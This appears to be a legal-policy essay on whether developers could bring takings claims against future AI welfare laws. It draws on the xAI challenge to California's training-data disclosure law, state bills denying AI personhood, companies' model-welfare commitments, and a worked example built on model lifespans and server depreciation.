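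Bernal's analysis of the takings claim stopped at whether xAI had identified any trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in its field. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI admitted in its complaint that many AI companies use some of the same datasets. The company did not allege that its own datasets were unique, much larger or smaller than its rivals', or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He did accept that datasets could be trade secrets in principle.

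The takings ruling was therefore narrow. Bernal found that xAI, based on the complaint it had filed, was not likely to prove that AB 2013 would reveal a trade secret. He did not need to decide whether xAI had notice, because that question arises only if there is property to take. PPC Land reports no ruling on xAI's expectations. The decision is not final, and xAI can still present specific evidence.

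xAI came closer on its free speech claim, where Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win. He rejected its claim that the law was too vague, partly because xAI had raised problems it did not face itself. The company had asked, for example, whether the law covered systems licensed from other developers, but had not said that it used any.

Bernal did agree that xAI had standing, because it had disclosed some information, clearly did not want to disclose more, and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. A developer therefore doesn't have to wait for a penalty before suing. But xAI sued only three days before its duty to disclose began, and the duty was in force by the time of the ruling. A company facing a conditional AI welfare rule whose condition had not yet been met would find it harder to show a credible threat of enforcement.

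A court hearing a challenge to an AI welfare rule might reach the question of notice sooner. Nobody can tell from a high-level summary whether it contains a secret. But if a law forbids a company to delete a particular model or sell access to it, the company can name the property and the lost revenue in its complaint. Although courts could still disagree about whether the weights are property under the Takings Clause, the company could easily avoid xAI's failure to be specific.

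### The Oregon drug price case and the appeal

The takings part of xAI's appeal will depend heavily on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on an Oregon drug-pricing law. The law requires manufacturers to report revenue and pricing data on drugs that cost more than $100 a month or whose prices have risen steeply. According to PYMNTS, the state may publish trade secrets in those reports only if it decides that doing so is in the public interest. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, sued in 2019, and a divided panel upheld the law.

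According to xAI, the Ninth Circuit panel in *Stolfi* refused to treat disclosure of trade secrets as a per se taking. Later Ninth Circuit panels have to follow that published decision unless the Supreme Court or a larger group of the circuit's judges changes the law. The decision therefore probably defeats xAI's main takings argument in the Ninth Circuit and leaves xAI with the Penn Central test.

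The panel then held that the drug makers had no reasonable investment-backed expectation of secrecy, because they worked in a highly regulated industry and should have known that legislators might require disclosure. PhRMA (2026) reads this to mean that such companies can never bring a takings claim over their trade secrets. PhRMA has an interest in making the ruling sound extreme, and Judge Bea relied on the narrower ground of Oregon's public interest exception. Even so, the majority's reasoning would let a government rely on general regulation of an industry without citing an earlier disclosure law.

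In its brief supporting PhRMA at the Supreme Court, xAI argues that *Stolfi* conflicts with *Monsanto*, because pesticide makers kept a valid expectation of secrecy despite decades of regulation. They kept it only for data covered by the explicit promise of secrecy. xAI's argument about where the doctrine could lead is stronger, since California has already used the prospect of regulation as an argument against a company whose industry had very little regulation.

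*Stolfi* does not require the Ninth Circuit to accept California's argument. Generative AI in early 2023 lacked the drug industry's long history of regulation, and the judges could limit the decision to fields that have one. If they extended it to AI, a state defending an AI welfare rule could say that any AI developer since 2023 should have expected new restrictions, whether or not a legislature had announced them. Early notice would then add less to the state's defense than supporters of early notice hope. The judges could also avoid the question by agreeing with Bernal that xAI's complaint was too general.

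xAI filed its opening brief in the appeal, No. 26-1591, on May 15, 2026. It called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on July 22 arguing that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) listed the briefing as ongoing that summer. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have heard argument or ruled by early December.

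The Supreme Court could change the law first. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), which uses a new Oregon official's name, PhRMA has asked the Court to decide whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on June 22 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case. They ask for such advice in only a small share of cases, so they may be interested, but they do not appear to have decided yet. A ruling for PhRMA could weaken the idea that regulation of an industry is enough notice by itself. That would make a specific AI welfare statute more useful to a government, which could not rely as easily on general regulation.

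### When xAI chooses to sue

xAI waited to sue until the last week before AB 2013 took effect, though California had enacted the law in the autumn of 2024. If announcing a rule mainly brought lawsuits forward, xAI might have sued that autumn. Even a facial takings claim would still have been in time when xAI sued, since the two-year period that the Ninth Circuit applies in California would have run until September 2026.

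xAI did much the same in Minnesota. The state enacted a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people on May 7, 2026, to take effect on August 1, and xAI sued on July 27. This time the delay hurt it. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that xAI's conduct "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm."

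The two cases are modest evidence against the prediction that a conditional AI welfare rule would prompt a lawsuit as soon as it passed. Both involve the same company, which wanted to block laws with fixed starting dates, not to obtain compensation. Such a company has reasons to wait, because the legislature may amend the law, officials may explain that a short disclosure is enough, and a judge is more likely to see a real threat when the duty is about to take effect. The Minnesota ruling now gives companies a reason to sue sooner, at least when they want an injunction.

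A conditional rule has no fixed starting date. xAI's behavior suggests that a company facing such a rule might wait until its condition looked likely to be met or had just been met.

### From disclosing data to restricting treatment

AB 2013 leaves xAI free to train and sell its models, while most AI welfare rules would restrict how owners treat their systems. Those restrictions would reveal nothing to rivals, so a company challenging one could not use xAI's argument that the law destroys its trade secrets. Musser advises legislators to consider rules about how AI systems must perform instead of treating disclosure as the safe first step, partly because performance rules can leave trade secrets intact.

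A ban on a model could cause a much greater financial loss than a requirement to publish a summary of the developer's data, though, because only the ban would stop the developer from selling access to the model.

xAI could cite statutes that protect trade secrets, but no comparable statute promises owners that they may delete a model or train it however they like. A company challenging an AI welfare rule would therefore have to rely on its general freedom to use its property. Hattingh's reply would also be weaker, because although California's many disclosure laws made another one easier to foresee, they protect consumers. Like AI security laws, they would give little notice of a rule meant to protect the model.

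xAI's case is a closer guide to the reporting duties that such a statute might include. A requirement to publish training methods, so that outsiders could judge whether they might cause suffering, could expose more valuable secrets than AB 2013 does. Sokhansanj points to a California safety law, SB 53, that lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A welfare statute could copy that provision, but companies might then remove the details of training that outsiders would most need to see. The legislature could instead have companies send full reports to a regulator and keep the secret parts confidential. In that case it should word any promise of confidentiality carefully, because a company could rely on it as Monsanto did.

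## What notice AI developers have had about AI welfare so far

xAI began developing its models in 2023, before anyone had introduced California's disclosure bill. A developer starting today has even less official warning about AI welfare, because no legislature appears to have considered a law that protects AI systems for their own sake. But developers have had plenty of unofficial warning, much of it from their own researchers.

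Suppose a developer begins a large training run in December 2026, and in 2028 Congress bans most uses of the resulting model because it may be able to suffer. A court hearing the takings claim would ask what the developer could reasonably have expected in December 2026. Company statements would help the government, while state laws would help the developer. The court would probably weigh this evidence using the three questions from *Commonwealth Edison*, the uranium cleanup case.

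### No law or bill protects AI for its own sake

As of December 2026, no country or US state appears to have enacted an AI welfare law, and no legislator appears to have introduced one. Private drafts exist, but without a legislative sponsor they are poor evidence of what legislators will do. *AI Welfare and the Law* (Busterna, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, has no provisions on the welfare or moral status of AI systems.

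*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) finds that no court or jurisdiction has recognized an AI system as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, but it never released documents to prove it, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

One published proposal resembles a conditional AI welfare rule. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, suggests adding a trigger to state laws that deny AI personhood. Legislators would have to review the law if a body such as the National Academies found that the scientific understanding of AI cognitive states had materially changed. Unlike a conditional AI welfare rule, the trigger would not impose duties on owners. No state has adopted Rost's trigger.

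The government would have much less evidence of notice than it had in *Good*, the Florida wetlands case, because it could cite no statute, regulation or refused permit about AI welfare.

### What developers have said about AI welfare

Developers could not easily claim they had never heard of AI welfare. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They urged AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. Kyle Fish, a co-author, went to work on the subject at Anthropic.

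Anthropic announced a research program on model welfare in April 2025 and published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 a month later. In November 2025 it made promises about retiring old models. The main one, described in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, is to keep the weights of every model in significant use for as long as the company exists. The company also promised to interview models before retiring them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that in a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement but included a request to standardize the process, which Anthropic then did. Anthropic described its commitments partly as precautions, given its uncertainty about "potential model welfare."

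In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full process for retiring models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists risks to "the welfare of the models themselves" among the downsides of retiring models. The same month, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to shape the model's behavior. The company wrote there that it did not know whether Claude was a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake), but thought the issue "live enough to warrant caution."

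*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman 2026) quotes that passage and criticizes it. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, says that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and that treating them as if they might will make them harder to control. His essay would help a developer show that well-informed people rejected the idea, but it would also help the government show that the whole industry knew about the debate. OpenAI had also acknowledged the debate in a 2025 version of its published rules for model behavior, which told models to treat the possibility of AI having subjective experience as a matter of debate.

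A court could hold these statements against companies that did not make them. In *Maritrans*, the barge case, the judge relied heavily on what people across the shipping industry believed in the 1980s. That approach would be fairer than looking only at each company's own words, which would penalize Anthropic for studying the issue and reward a rival for ignoring it. If developers thought welfare research would weaken their takings claims, their lawyers might advise them to do less of it.

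Anthropic's promises could also reduce its loss from some welfare rules. A ban on deleting weights would cost the company little if it already planned to keep them. But the promises don't include giving up profitable uses of a model or training methods, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic expected a law to restrict either. The company could argue that its voluntary measures made legislation seem less likely.

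### Laws that deny AI personhood or sentience

Legislatures have considered the legal status of AI, mostly to deny it personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and four enacted laws, as of September 2026. The table lists the four laws and several of the bills.

| State | What the measure does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Enacted 2022 |
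| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state code | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids state and local bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI | Enacted 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software, hardware and machines from "person" in the state code | Enacted April 2026 |
| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Would bar AI personhood | House passed it 94 to 2; no final passage by September 2026 |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar legal personhood | In a House committee in April 2026; not law by September |
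| Missouri (HB 1746) | Would declare AI non-sentient "for all purposes under State law" | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin (AB 959) | Would declare AI not conscious and bar it from marrying or holding rights | Not law by September 2026 |

The four enacted laws do less than the bills, and none declares that AI cannot be conscious. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban on AI personhood from its bill and enacted only a definition, although AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans. Tennessee's law is also a definition, according to the summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) shows that the sponsors had also wanted to exclude AI from the legal meaning of "life," but the summary of the enacted version mentions only "person."

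The declarations about AI minds are in the pending or failed bills. Ohio's bill would deny that any AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings." Missouri's *HB 1746* uses the same phrase. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, many of them share nearly identical text, and they have faced almost no organized opposition.

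Most sponsors had aims other than settling how owners may treat AI. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a committee that the farm industry had raised the issue because it feared personhood for animals. She knew of no campaign for nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive." *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) explains that Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wanted to stop people from blaming an AI system for harm they had caused. He was also motivated by a religious belief that only humans bear God's image.

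### Whether these laws strengthen a developer's claim

A developer would argue that it relied on what legislatures had said. Several states had considered whether AI could have legal status and decided it could not. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than "a hammer would," as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Nearly every member of the state House voted for the bill. Rost notes that none of these measures has an expiration date or a procedure for reviewing new science. An investor who read them could reasonably conclude that legislators were unlikely to restrict an AI product to protect the AI itself.

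This is fairly persuasive as a political forecast. A 94-to-2 vote is good evidence about what Oklahoma's House would do in the next few years, even if its members knew little about consciousness. The bills might help a developer more than the Coast Guard's abandoned proposal helped Maritrans. The Coast Guard gave up its proposal only because of the cost, while a state that declared AI nonsentient would have rejected the reason for a welfare law.

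But a law that denies AI personhood does not guarantee that owners may treat AI as they like. Idaho's statute denies personhood to nonhuman animals in the same sentence as AI, yet a farmer in Idaho can still go to jail for cruelty to a cow. When Utah's legislature debated its law, Representative Norm Thurston, who supported it, said the state already had ways to ensure that people treat animals humanely without making animals persons. Senator Michael Kennedy thought the legislature could even give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights without calling it a person. According to the Missouri House of Representatives, Missouri's bill would itself require owners to supervise AI systems that could affect people's welfare, property or public safety. That requirement would weaken a Missouri developer's argument that the bill led it to expect to be left alone.

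The wording of a welfare rule could affect whether it conflicts with Utah law, which defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or another legal person. A ban on certain training methods would place a duty on the developer without giving the model any rights. A rule that let a guardian sue in the model's name would be more likely to conflict with the statute.

Utah could change its position even if there were a direct conflict, because one legislature cannot bind the next. But a government that breaks a promise may still have to pay for a taking, as in *Monsanto*. A stronger answer to a takings claim is that the personhood laws contain no promise to developers and mostly govern how courts and agencies classify AI. A developer that read Idaho's law as a guarantee would be in a worse position than the employer in *Concrete Pipe*, which had at least relied on a specific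 cap.

These laws are also state laws, so they are weak evidence of what Congress would do. None of the four enacted laws is from California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The laws would help a developer more in a takings claim against a state that enacted one, and a declaration that AI is nonsentient would help more than a definition of "person."

The laws give the government a little evidence of notice too. Legislators had no reason to forbid AI personhood unless they thought someone might try to recognize it, so a developer that followed these debates knew that the status of AI was a political issue. But this notice is weak, because all a developer could clearly learn from the debates was that proposals to protect AI would meet strong resistance.

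### Is AI development highly regulated?

The first *Commonwealth Edison* question is whether the company operated in a highly regulated industry. The government could cite California's training-data law, AB 2013, its safety law, SB 53, and the steady flow of new proposals. A Tennessee senator proposed making some training of AI companions a felony. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator existed. *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-pricing case, shows that the Ninth Circuit can infer a great deal from general regulation of an industry.

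The developer has the better argument. Pension law was 40 years old when Congress allowed the cuts at issue in *King*, while AB 2013 had been in force for less than a year in December 2026. Federal law is especially sparse. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That law covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, and does not address how companies treat their models. Proposed bills add little, since the court in *Love Terminal* gave almost no weight to bills that Congress had failed to pass.

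Federal policy also pointed toward fewer rules. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* reports that the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The administration soon took an interest in a Utah bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). A developer could say that it planned for light regulation because the federal government had announced it.

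The order is useful evidence of expectations but not a promise. A president can revoke an executive order, and this one did not cancel any state law by itself. That would require Congress to override the law or a federal court to find that it conflicted with the Constitution or federal law. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that states also kept regulating AI despite the administration's efforts. A developer could therefore have doubted that state regulation would stop, but it would still have had little reason to think that AI was already as regulated as coal mining or pensions.

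The government has only a weak argument for answering yes to this question. Even if a court accepted that argument, the developer could still object that the existing laws protect people, not models.

### Did developers know of the problem?

On the second question, the government has much better evidence. By December 2026, Anthropic had published material for more than a year and a half on whether its models might have welfare. Other developers could read it, and some of their leaders had publicly argued against it. In April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, reported structures resembling emotions that influenced a model's behavior. The team cautioned that the finding does not show whether models feel anything.

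The debate extended beyond one company. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade.

The developer would answer that it knew only of a debate about AI welfare. Commonwealth Edison had conceded that its industry knew about the contamination, but no scientific test could have given a developer comparable knowledge about suffering in AI. In November 2026, researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic measured whether five leading models showed consideration for one another's welfare. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), the resulting paper, called it "uncertain and contested" whether models have welfare interests.

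In *The Rights Monster*, the prominent critics Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argued that the design of current neural networks made consciousness unlikely, though they did not rule out artificial consciousness. According to *What should AI be to us?* (Ford, 2026), the Associated Press told journalists in 2026 that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand." The AP's style guide is the most widely used in American journalism, so a developer could hardly have been careless for agreeing with it.

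The result depends on whether a court describes the problem as AI suffering or as a serious risk of it. A large developer knew of the risk by 2026, but nobody knew whether AI systems suffer. Describing the problem as a risk suits a precautionary law better, because the legislature would also be acting on a risk. But it weakens the government's evidence, because people know of many possible risks that never lead to legislation. This is the developer's weakest answer of the three, though a court should not treat it as equivalent to Edison's concession.

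The date of the investment also matters. A developer that started training in early 2023 did so before *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* was published and before Anthropic made any welfare commitments. A court that relied on statements from 2025 to show what the developer knew in 2023 would repeat the mistake in *Good*, where the judge counted laws passed after the purchase.

### Could a developer have anticipated a welfare rule?

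The third question sets a low bar, but the government would still have to find an existing law that a welfare rule would extend.

The best candidate for existing notice is animal welfare law. Legislatures have long restricted what people may do to property that can suffer, without waiting for a complete theory of consciousness. Busterna points out that animal protection can rest on observable signs such as responses to pain. Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. If good evidence of suffering in AI appeared, a developer could not be very surprised that a legislature wanted to extend the same principle to AI.

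That argument shows what a legislature might do after a scientific change, but not that the change was reasonably foreseeable within the life of the investment. Suppose a developer accepted the upper survey figure, a 30 percent chance of inner experience in some AI systems within ten years, and thought there was a 20 percent chance that Congress would respond in that decade by restricting models like its own. The chance of a restriction on that basis would be 6 percent over ten years, and lower over the three years in which the model might earn most of its revenue. A sensible investor might mention such a risk to shareholders and still invest.

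The coal company in *Appolo Fuels* made a similar argument and lost, but the mining act had already set out the procedure and grounds for the restriction. A developer in December 2026 had no equivalent text. Its position was closer to that of Maritrans, though even Maritrans had more notice, because an agency had once formally proposed the rule.

The government's argument that developers had notice could be stronger for some duties than for others. Anthropic already keeps the weights of its retired models and publishes welfare assessments, so a law requiring large developers to do the same would be relatively easy to foresee. The government could make a similar argument about limits on training, because legislators have proposed restricting some kinds of training to protect people. A ban on selling access to a working model, imposed to protect the model itself, would cost developers the most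 and be much harder to foresee, because no company has adopted such a limit and no legislator has proposed one.

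## A conditional AI welfare statute worked through with dates and figures

A developer that starts training in December 2026 can argue that no statute sets out when, how or why the government might restrict its model. Congress could remove that argument by enacting a conditional AI welfare rule. The statute, companies and losses in this example are hypothetical, but the figures for how long models and chips last are real. Those lifespans affect the result at least as much as notice does.

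### The statute and the three owners

The president signs the statute in January 2027. It lists several markers of sentience and names the National Academies of Sciences, a private institution that advises the federal government, to determine whether AI systems have them. Tony Rost suggested the same body in The Regulatory Review. If the Academies find the markers in a class of AI systems, owners have two years to stop running those systems on tasks that produce the markers. Owners may keep the weights, sell access for other tasks and use their chips however they like. The Academies make the finding in January 2030, so the ban begins in January 2032.

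Three companies each invest $2 billion, half in training a model that the finding will cover and half in servers to run it.

- **The 2025 owner** invests in July 2025, with no official warning.
- **The 2028 owner** invests in July 2028, when it can read the statute but cannot know whether the Academies will ever make the finding.
- **The 2031 owner** invests in July 2031, when it knows about the finding and the date of the ban.

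Each company might lose 30 percent of its investment, or $600 million, if few of its customers use the model for the banned tasks, and 90 percent, or $1.8 billion, if nearly all of them do. To isolate the effect of notice, suppose at first that each investment keeps its full value until the ban begins. This assumption is unrealistic for AI but would be roughly true of land.

### Running the Penn Central test

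The character of the government action is the same for all three owners. The ban limits how they use their property and transfers nothing to the government. The Academies' finding also links the harm to the owners' conduct, and a similar link made the burden on oil barges easier to justify in *Maritrans*. The owners would reply that the statute makes a handful of companies pay for a moral aim the whole public shares. A court would probably find that this factor slightly favors the government, so the result depends mainly on the other two factors.

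| Owner | Loss of 30 percent ($600 million) | Loss of 90 percent ($1.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Probably loses, because the impact is too small | Has a real chance of winning |
| 2028 | Probably loses, because the impact is too small | Probably loses, because of notice |
| 2031 | Probably loses, because the impact is too small | Almost certainly loses, because of notice |

At a 30 percent loss, the government would win those three cases even if Congress had never warned the owners, because the Federal Circuit knew of no taking where the loss was below 50 percent.

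At a 90 percent loss in value, the 2025 owner has the best claim. It paid for the model and servers before any legislature had considered an AI welfare law, so the government could cite only company statements and academic debate as earlier notice. The statute gave the owner five years to prepare for a possible ban, but only after it had spent the money. The owner could still lose, because others have lost takings claims over drops in value of about 90 percent, and a court might think a company in a new industry should expect new rules.

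The 2028 owner would argue that it had read the statute, put the chance of a ban at perhaps 20 percent and reasonably gone ahead. The government's best answer is *Appolo Fuels*, in which a coal company lost about as much under a statute that also set out its grounds and procedure in advance. The 2028 owner has a somewhat better case than the coal company did, because the danger from mining was better known. *Palazzolo* also prevents the court from treating the statute's date as automatically decisive, but the government would probably still win.

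The 2031 owner has a very weak argument that the ban upset its expectations, because it bought servers and trained a model for tasks that it knew would be illegal six months later. To recover, it would have to persuade a court that the ban was too unreasonable for advance warning to excuse.

Suppose instead that Congress waited until the Academies published their finding in January 2030, then immediately passed the same ban, effective January 2032. The 2025 owner's position would be about the same, and the 2031 owner would still have bought with full knowledge. Only the 2028 owner would be much better off, because it would have invested before the statute existed. Enacting the rule in 2027 therefore changes one of the six results, and its benefit is limited to investments that companies make between 2027 and 2030 and that later lose most of their value.

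### How a warning changes the investment itself

Early notice might also reduce the losses, whether or not it weakens the claims. Suppose the 2028 owner expects its $2 billion investment to return $2.6 billion if no ban comes and $260 million if one does. With a 20 percent chance of a ban, the average return is $2.13 billion, so the company invests. If the chance rises to 30 percent, the average falls to $1.9 billion, and the company either doesn't invest or builds a system for other tasks. The investment loses money on average once the chance of a ban passes about 26 percent.

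The company would not change its mind if it expected the government to cover the whole loss, because it would receive $2.6 billion either way and the public would bear the risk. This is a better reason to count notice against the 2028 owner than the windfall argument in *Palazzolo*, because it doesn't depend on the company having bought anything at a discount. However, Congress might impose bans too readily if it never had to pay for them. Leaving the 2025 owner's claim intact partly addresses this worry, since Congress would still face some of the cost of a ban that reached older investments.

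### How long models stay in service

An investment made in 2025 is unlikely to keep its full value until 2032. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates when models are retired, and most of the model names in it include the version's date. Measured from those version dates, Claude Opus 4.1 was available for 12 months, Claude Opus 4 for 13 and Claude 3 Haiku for about 25. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says that the company has deprecated most models around a year after their release.

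OpenAI keeps some models longer. It plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months, and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini in January 2027, after about 30 months.

If models stay in service for at most 30 months, one released on the last day of 2026 will be out of service by the middle of 2029, before the Academies make their finding. It would have to last twice as long to reach the start of the ban.

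A retired model may still be worth something. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make old models public again one day. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity so that a customer can keep using a model after its shutdown. Data and techniques from an old model may also be useful in its successors. But a company that has already stopped selling general access to a model would struggle to show that a ban on some uses of the model caused a large financial loss.

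### How much of the hardware is left

Chips and buildings last longer than models. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, which is called depreciation. The cost not yet depreciated is the equipment's book value. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as depreciating servers and networking equipment over about six years and data centers over seven to 40 years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* reports that Meta has used 5.5 years for most servers and network equipment since January 2025.

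The table gives the share of the original cost that would remain on the books at the start of 2032 if companies bought the assets evenly through the year and depreciated them by the same amount each year.

| Asset | Bought in 2025 | Bought in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with a six-year life | 0% | 8% |
| Servers with a 5.5-year life | 0% | 2% |
| Servers with a three-year life | 0% | 0% |
| Data centers with a seven-year life | 7% | 21% |
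| Data centers with a 40-year life | 84% | 86% |

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) estimates that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centers. If the four companies together spent $730 billion in those proportions, about $40 billion of the servers' cost would remain on the books in 2032, and the data centers would add between $55 billion and $220 billion. In total, between 13 and 36 percent of the 2026 spending would still have book value when the ban began.

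That range is rough and probably too high for AI, because the total includes other spending. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter. Most of the remaining value is in buildings, which owners could still fill with servers that do other work if some uses of some models were banned.

Book value is only a stand-in for what a court would want to know. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that it does not show what a chip would sell for today and can differ from what the chip will earn for its owner. People disagree about whether book value is too high or too low. According to National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry thinks companies replace this hardware every two to three years, while the chipmaker Nvidia defends lives of four to six years. Fortune (2026) reports an argument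 similar to Burry's, that AI hardware becomes obsolete well before the five or six years companies use in their accounts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

If Burry is right, servers bought before 2027 will be worth little by the time of the finding. If Nadella is right, some may still earn money in 2032, and their owners could claim more than book value. A company making that claim would have to explain why it had told investors the same servers would be fully depreciated by then.

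### The three owners with realistic asset lives

Suppose each model earns its money evenly over 30 months and servers lose value evenly over six years. The table shows the most each owner could lose in January 2032, on the extreme assumption that the ban makes both the model and the servers worthless.

| Owner | Value left in the model | Value left in the servers | Largest possible loss, as a share of $2 billion |
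|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None; retired by January 2028 | None | 0% |
| 2028 | None; retired by January 2031 | $417 million | 21% |
| 2031 | $800 million | $917 million | 86% |

Only the 2031 owner could lose more than half of its investment, and it knew exactly what was coming. The 2028 owner's claim, which early enactment was supposed to defeat, now fails because the loss is too small. An investment made in July 2028 would have to last seven years to lose half its value in January 2032, and 35 years to lose 90 percent.

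The two-year delay is much of the reason early notice matters so little here. If the ban began on the day of the finding in January 2030, the 2028 owner's model would be 18 months old, with $400 million of its value left, and its servers would be worth $750 million. The company could then lose up to 57.5 percent of its investment, which is enough for notice to matter. Its actual loss would be smaller if the servers could do other work, although its lawyers would ask the court to consider the model separately. So a warning three years before the finding helps a legislature little if it plans to give owners two years after the finding, but helps more if it wants to stop the suffering immediately, because the warning partly replaces the delay.

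Long contracts are the main exception. Alphabet reported that at the end of September 2026 it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations (quoted in Fitzgerald). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) notes that these commitments run past 2031. Meta has agreed to lease data centers in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029, in projects expected to cost $41 billion in total.

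A company that signed such a contract in 2026 and paid under it in 2030 would argue that it invested in 2026, before the statute gave it notice. That seems right if it could not cancel, because a warning is useless to a company already bound to pay. It would be wrong for an optional renewal in 2029. Even if the investment is dated to 2026, the company would have to show that it could not use the building or electricity for anything else.

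### Changing the statute

Drafting choices matter most for owners like the one that invested in 2028, and they will matter more if models start to last longer. The comparison below again assumes that this owner loses 90 percent of its investment.

| Change to the 2027 statute | Effect on the 2028 owner's claim | What the government risks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding resolution instead of a statute | Much stronger | It has no procedure or grounds to cite as notice |
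| Bill that fails | Usually stronger still | The owner cites the rejection |
| Vague trigger | Somewhat stronger | Disputes over what the trigger means |
| Exemption for systems that exist in 2027 | No direct change | Repealing the exemption could be a taking |
| License with stated terms | Weaker | The terms may limit the government too |
| Built-in compensation procedure | About the same | Higher spending, and less caution by investors |

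Suppose that in January 2027 Congress only passes a resolution saying that it may one day need to protect AI systems. As an official act, this would be better evidence than academic articles. But the 2028 owner could not learn from it which systems Congress might protect, who would decide or what owners would have to stop doing. The resolution might still change what companies do. Rost describes a 1996 law that barred a federal health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. The law did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for it fell 96 percent. Because that law controlled money, a resolution would probably have a smaller effect. Still, any company that became more cautious would lose less in a later ban.

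If Congress studies the evidence and then votes a bill down, the failed bill could be worse for the government than no bill, because the 2028 owner could make the argument Maritrans made about double hulls. If the bill dies only because the session ends, a court might give it almost no weight.

A vague trigger, such as "when the evidence warrants protection," would weaken the comparison with *Appolo Fuels*. But scientists may abandon a specific marker that Congress wrote into the statute, so Congress could let the Academies revise the markers every two years and require them to publish each revision. A company investing in July 2028 would then have notice of the 2028 version, but would have a fair complaint if the Academies found sentience in 2030 using a marker that nobody had previously suggested.

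Congress might also put an expiration date on the statute, as Rost recommends for laws that deny AI personhood. A statute that expired in January 2037 would give the 2028 owner ample warning about its model and servers. It would give less warning that Congress would later extend the ban to 2050, which might matter to the owner of a specialized building with a 40-year life. The government could answer that legislatures often renew expiring laws.

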